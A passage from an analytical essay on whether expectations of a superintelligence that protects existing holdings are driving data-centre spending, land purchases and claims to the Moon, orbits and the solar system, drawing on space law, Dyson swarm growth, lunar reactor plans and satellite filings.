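The big technology companies mostly fit the first two columns. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries", so it seems willing to rely partly on other providers' capacity. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% in the third quarter, which suggests that customers are using much of what it builds. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also reads the October results as a sign of strong demand for AI. But this evidence does little to rule out that the companies expect a freeze, because a company preparing for one would still rent out its data centres until it came.

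The large share of spending that goes to chips is more informative about buyers' motives, since a buyer who wanted permanent holdings would favour land. It is much harder to tell whether companies buy chips to meet demand or to win the AI race, because the same chips serve both purposes and a company may need to win the race to keep its customers.

Investors don't seem to expect compute holdings to be frozen either. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November survey in which only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending. If they expected today's data centres to become permanently protected shares of the world's wealth, more would probably want companies to build faster.

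Land deals support the same conclusion. The Georgia developer sold to Amazon after a year, and the entrepreneurs seeking places in the Texas queue also want to sell. They leave assets idle, as someone expecting a freeze might, but only until they find a buyer. Amazon does buy land outright, but 40,000 acres worldwide is very little, and a company that expected a freeze would also have good reason to buy cheap land far from any power line.

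Some farmers refuse almost any price for their land. One in Wisconsin turned down $80 million, which matches the last column better than anything the technology companies have done. Jacobs explains that many owners see their land as a legacy. An observer who hadn't heard their reasons could easily mistake them for people preparing for a freeze.

None of the executives, regulators and officials quoted in these reports gives an expected freeze as a reason for buying anything. This is weak evidence, because news reports quote only a little of what companies tell investors, and a company with such a plan would have good reason not to reveal it, since that would raise the price of whatever it wanted to buy. If an expected freeze had added 2% to the four largest companies' spending in 2026, that would be about $15 billion, and nobody outside the companies could detect it. The evidence does make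 it unlikely that an expected freeze is a main reason for the boom.

### Compute loses value while its owner waits

Compute is an unusual holding because its owner can use it to build the AI that might impose the freeze. It also loses value quickly. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years, $100 million of chips bought today will be worth at most $25 million in four years. The same money invested at 5% a year will grow to about $122 million, enough to buy nearly five times as much compute as it would today.

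A buyer who only wants to hold a lot of compute at the freeze should therefore buy it shortly before, unless renting out the chips earns enough to cover their loss in value. If everyone waited, chip factories could not keep up and prices would rise sharply. Careful buyers would sign contracts for future chips, or buy the factories and power stations that would be in short supply. A company in the AI race cannot wait, because it needs this year's chips to train this year's models. Heavy spending on chips years before anyone expects a freeze is therefore a sign of the AI race or ordinary demand.

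Protecting holdings after the freeze would not stop chips from ageing. If the world's total compute doubled every two years, a company that owned 10% of it and never bought another chip would own less than 1% after seven years. A data centre's building and power connection would last longer than its chips. Clancy and Naugle treat data centres as long-lived buildings whose equipment is replaced over time, though they note that many older ones lack the power supply and liquid cooling that new chips need.

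Chips that become worthless after five years could still bring lasting gains to a company that used them to win the AI race, because the winner might set the date on which holdings are frozen or the rules for dividing unclaimed resources.

A race for resources could also make superintelligence arrive sooner, as the critic of Maresca's model said heavy saving could. This could happen even if the participants had no interest in AI. For example, an investor who built a power station in the hope that existing holdings would be frozen would want to sell its electricity in the meantime, and data centre operators would be eager to buy it.

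## Claims to orbits, the Moon and the solar system

Almost every data centre, power station and farm on Earth already has an owner whom a superintelligence could protect. But nobody owns the Moon, the asteroids or the sunlight that misses the Earth, which together offer far more resources than everything people own. A promise to protect existing holdings would therefore not settle who gets these resources, and a country or company might hope to influence that decision by arriving first.

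### What anyone can own in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and everything else in space, whether by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation. A country that builds a lunar base therefore gains no title to the ground. It still owns the base, and other countries must act with "due regard" for its activities there.

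Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can own minerals and ice extracted in space, because the treaty has no rule about them. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but fishermen own their catch. Critics reply that a company that removes all the ice from a crater has more or less appropriated the crater. The amounts so far have been tiny. Japan kept the few grams of asteroid samples that its spacecraft brought home, the United States kept about 120 grams, and hardly anybody objected.

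If an AI applied the American rule at the freeze, it would protect ownership of lunar ice that had already been mined, but not of ice still in the ground. Miners who foresaw this would have a reason to dig up more than they could use, much as tuna boats fished harder before the Phoenix Islands closed to fishing.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, add safety zones. A country announces an area around its operations where others' activities could cause harmful interference, and others are supposed to consult it before going in. The zone should be no bigger than the work requires, and it ends when the work does. Signatories also agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The accords are not legally binding, and China and Russia have not signed them.

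A freeze could make these temporary zones permanent if the AI treated every zone then in use as a boundary. A zone with a radius of one kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres, roughly one 12-millionth of the Moon's surface. A handful of such zones could still cover the best sites, because only a few ridges near the poles get sunlight for most of the year and lie close to craters that probably hold ice.

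### How a short lead could last

MacAskill worries that one country could use resources from space to outgrow all the others. He and his colleague Fin Moorhouse point to Russia as a precedent on land. Its territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it is still powerful today largely because of that land. Latecomers to space would have to lift their equipment out of the Earth's gravity, while those already there could build with material from asteroids.

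Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the competition into three stages. In the first, somebody may gain control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, rivals compete for the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm, an enormous number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. If nobody wins that stage either, they compete for the galaxy. Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%. That leaves almost nothing for the contest for the galaxy to settle, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could probably stop anyone else from leaving the solar system.

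Dyson swarms favour whoever starts first because the first panels can power the machines that make more. In a plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, the builders collect 99% of their material in the last 4 years of a 31-year project. Stone calculates that the panels would cover about 80 times their original area after four years, so a rival would by then need $40 billion to match a project that began with $500 million. Stone concedes that the course of such a competition is hard to predict.

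The general point doesn't depend on these numbers. If two rivals start with equal amounts of machinery and grow at the same rate, the one that starts *L* years earlier stays ahead by a factor of

*2^(L/d)*,

where *d* is the time in years that their machinery takes to double. If it doubles every year, a one-year lead makes the leader twice as large. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader about 4,000 times as large.

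Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that the contest for the Sun adds much. He suspects Earth has enough room for growth that a leader whose growth kept accelerating would gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space, though he says he may be wrong. Stone answers that growth on Earth will eventually reach a limit, and that a country behind on Earth could overtake the leader by investing in space first. Another commenter thinks this is unlikely, because anyone with machines that could build a Dyson swarm could also use them to multiply factories on Earth, and no rival would wait a year before doing the same.

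Davidson's doubt seems reasonable if nobody builds an AI that protects existing holdings, but such an AI would weaken it. The leader on Earth could no longer seize what others held there, so it would have to buy their holdings or expand into unowned places, the largest of which would be space. The leader might still win space without a race if it also wrote the AI's instructions about unclaimed resources.

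### Keeping what one has taken

Arriving first is worth little if a stronger rival can take the prize afterwards. Stone guesses that in a conflict between two stars that each had a Dyson swarm, the attacker would have to spend about five times as much as the defender. If the same ratio held for an asteroid worth 100, its owner could deter rivals by spending 20 on defence, because capturing it would then take 100, and the owner would keep the remaining 80. If an attacker only had to match the defender's spending, the owner would have to spend the full 100 and gain nothing, so nobody would have a reason to hurry to claim the asteroid.

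Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth within the solar system. Great distances help defenders between the stars, but asteroids and planets are much closer together, and Stone expects fights between early spacecraft to favour the attacker. Large, thin solar panels may also be easy targets because they can't move quickly. A rival could also shade an owner's panels without touching them by putting its own closer to the Sun. A boundary-preserving AI would need a rule about whether shading counts as crossing a boundary.

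As with open land on Earth, a claimant who expected a superintelligence to protect existing holdings would only have to keep its claim until that protection began, so arriving early could be worthwhile even where attack is easy.

The first to arrive might also try to keep everyone else on the ground. In a podcast from Forethought (2026), Davidson and the physicist Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States could "pull up the ladder". SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its largest rocket, Starship, is flying. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to dominate space but refrain from using it.

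Moorhouse investigated a cruder method, filling the orbits around the Earth with debris. In a discussion of *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, he explains that he decided this was a much smaller danger than it had first seemed. If a rocket hit seven pieces on average and any hit destroyed it, only about one launch in 1,100 would get through. But according to Forethought's summary of the article, rockets currently have no tough shielding because collisions are so rare. If shielding stopped five of the seven pieces, about one launch in seven would survive. Moorhouse thinks there could be much better ways than debris to block launches.

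### A reactor, a million satellites and a place in line

On 31 July 2025, NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon. China and Russia had announced at least three times since March 2024 that they would build one together by the mid-2030s. According to SpaceDaily, Duffy warned that the first country to build one "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" and so hinder a planned American base.

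Scientific American explains how a country could control land on the Moon by building a reactor there, even though a treaty forbids owning the Moon. The duty of due regard would require other countries not to interfere with such sensitive equipment, and the reactor's owner could use that duty to keep them away from the surrounding area.

Keeping that control would require a working reactor, which nobody has yet built for the Moon. NASA has spent $200 million on small space reactors since 2000, and none is ready to fly. OPB's *NASA plans to put a nuclear reactor on the moon* (2025) cites an estimated cost of about $3 billion over five years. SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative* reports that President Trump has since asked for a lunar reactor ready to launch by 2030.

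Duffy also gave more ordinary reasons. NEI Magazine's *NASA fast tracks lunar reactor plan* quotes him on supporting a future lunar economy, generating power on Mars and strengthening national security in space. NASA Watch's *Let's Do Nukes On The Moon* calls the reactor a smart idea but asks whether any Americans will be there to switch it on, and compares the plan to building a boat shed before buying the boat. An unused reactor would look much more like a claim to the site than a source of power.

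Duffy's warning is better evidence of a race for position than anything the companies building data centres in Texas have said, because he gave the risk of a rival's claim as a reason to hurry. But he was worried about access for NASA's astronauts, which makes sense whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX made a much larger request, applying to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, according to a notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which licenses American satellites. About 17,000 satellites orbit the Earth now, according to figures in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026), so a million would be about 59 times as many.

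A licence would let SpaceX operate the satellites and use certain radio frequencies, although the FCC notes that the satellites would mainly communicate by laser. SpaceX would not own the orbits, but later operators would have to find room among a million satellites.

The FCC normally requires an operator to launch half its satellites within six years of getting a licence and the rest within nine. For SpaceX, that would mean launching about 230 a day for the first six years and twice as many for the next three. If each satellite lasted five years, the company would then have to replace nearly 550 a day to keep the full number in orbit. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive some of its rules. A waiver of the launch deadlines would let a company keep such a licence far more cheaply.

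SpaceX's main stated reason for the project is to "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (Fortune, 2026). The company also called it a first step towards a civilisation that can use all of the Sun's power. This is weak evidence that SpaceX plans to win the contest for the Sun that Stone describes, because it is a grand phrase in a licence application. The business case depends on Starship lowering launch costs to around $100 per kilogram or less, as Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?* explains.

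In December 2025, Chinese organisations filed for about 200,000 satellites with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that registers satellite frequencies and their associated orbits. Nearly all of the satellites would be in two constellations. Countries that file later generally have to avoid interfering with satellites in earlier filings.

To keep their priority, they must start using the frequencies within seven years. They must then launch a tenth of the satellites within two more years, half within five and all within seven. The first target would require about 20,000 satellites by the end of 2034. If they miss a target, the ITU reduces the size of the constellation it recognises.

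Countries list orbits and frequencies in a filing but do not have to justify them, so outsiders can only guess at China's reasons. It may intend to build the satellites, or it may want to stop SpaceX from getting priority everywhere. Filing costs far less than building, which tempts countries to ask for more than they need. In 2021, for example, Rwanda, which has no rockets, filed for more than 300,000 satellites. Like the Texas electricity queue, the ITU's register is a poor guide to what anyone will build.

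### Claiming now or waiting

If a superintelligence designed machines that double their own mass every month, the few months around its arrival would matter more than the decade before. Suppose a country had spent that decade putting 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon. A rival with the same designs could draw level by landing 100 tonnes in the month the superintelligence arrived, without the ten years of effort. If the rival landed 1,000 tonnes instead, it would have ten times as much machinery, and the first country would need about three extra months of growth to catch up.

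Waiting could also be much cheaper. Lifting 100 tonnes into low orbit costs $300 million at $3,000 per kilogram, roughly today's price, but would cost only $10 million at $100 per kilogram. Reaching the Moon costs more, but cheaper rockets would lower that cost too.

This argument for waiting is strongest for countries that expect to have the new machines as soon as anyone else. A country that expects to fall behind in AI cannot count on catching up on the Moon, so it has more reason to claim something while it still can. Its claim would serve as insurance, as ordinary holdings do for a power that might lose the AI race.

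The argument also fails if the AI honours claims that exist only on paper. A cheap filing made today could then secure more than 100 tonnes of machinery would. I would not rely on the AI honouring such claims. In 1976, several countries on the equator claimed the part of the geostationary orbit directly above them, where a satellite appears motionless from the ground, and the countries with satellites ignored the claims. The builders of a superintelligence would have little reason to show more respect for a rival's paper claims, though they might be tempted to honour their own government's.

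Legal precedents may outlast equipment, since faster rockets don't make them obsolete. *Governance in Space* (Osburg and Lee, 2022) argues that whichever country or group first defines detailed rules for using space resources will gain an advantage. If most countries accept a keep-out zone around one small reactor, they may find it hard to object later to a much larger zone around a factory that builds copies of itself. A government that understood this might want a small reactor on the Moon soon, even if it expected the reactor to be worthless within twenty years.

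### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

MacAskill would like countries to agree that the Outer Space Treaty forbids anyone from gaining space resources simply by seizing them first. He and Moorhouse think that if such seizures clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they were still strong enough. MacAskill's milder suggestions, also published by Forethought, include requiring many countries to approve a claim before anyone can use it. He thinks new laws could include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, and that few people would object at this stage.

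He complains that governments don't discuss these proposals seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. Their indifference could be useful, since 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that countries may find it easiest to agree on matters that aren't urgent, such as settling other stars, where no country yet has assets to protect.

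Some limits could be delayed until they are needed. MacAskill suggests starting them when AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes a tripwire when people are close to exploiting one eighth of the solar system's resources. Three more doublings would use up the rest. That would leave about sixty years to change course at a growth rate of 3.5% a year, but only three months if space industry doubled every month. Governments would therefore have to settle the details of any limit long before it took effect.

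A ban on seizures would also leave open who may eventually use the resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared them the common heritage of mankind and called for a system to share the benefits once mining was about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty countries have joined, and none is a leading space power. Countries that expected to mine had little to gain from sharing with those that could not. The prospect of superintelligence might make them more willing to share, because today's leaders in space can't be sure of leading after it arrives. Parrack and Davidson discuss how this could shape a wider bargain between the United States and China even if no race in space happens.

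Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. If its industry in space doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that year, so a leading country might keep to the treaty for decades and give notice just as breaking it became worthwhile. A boundary-preserving AI could close this loophole if its builders wrote the rules for unclaimed resources into its instructions from the start. For instance, it could protect a reactor as equipment and keep others at a safe distance while the reactor was running, without treating the surrounding land as a holding. NASA would then have a reason to land a reactor if it needed the power, but no reason to get there before China.
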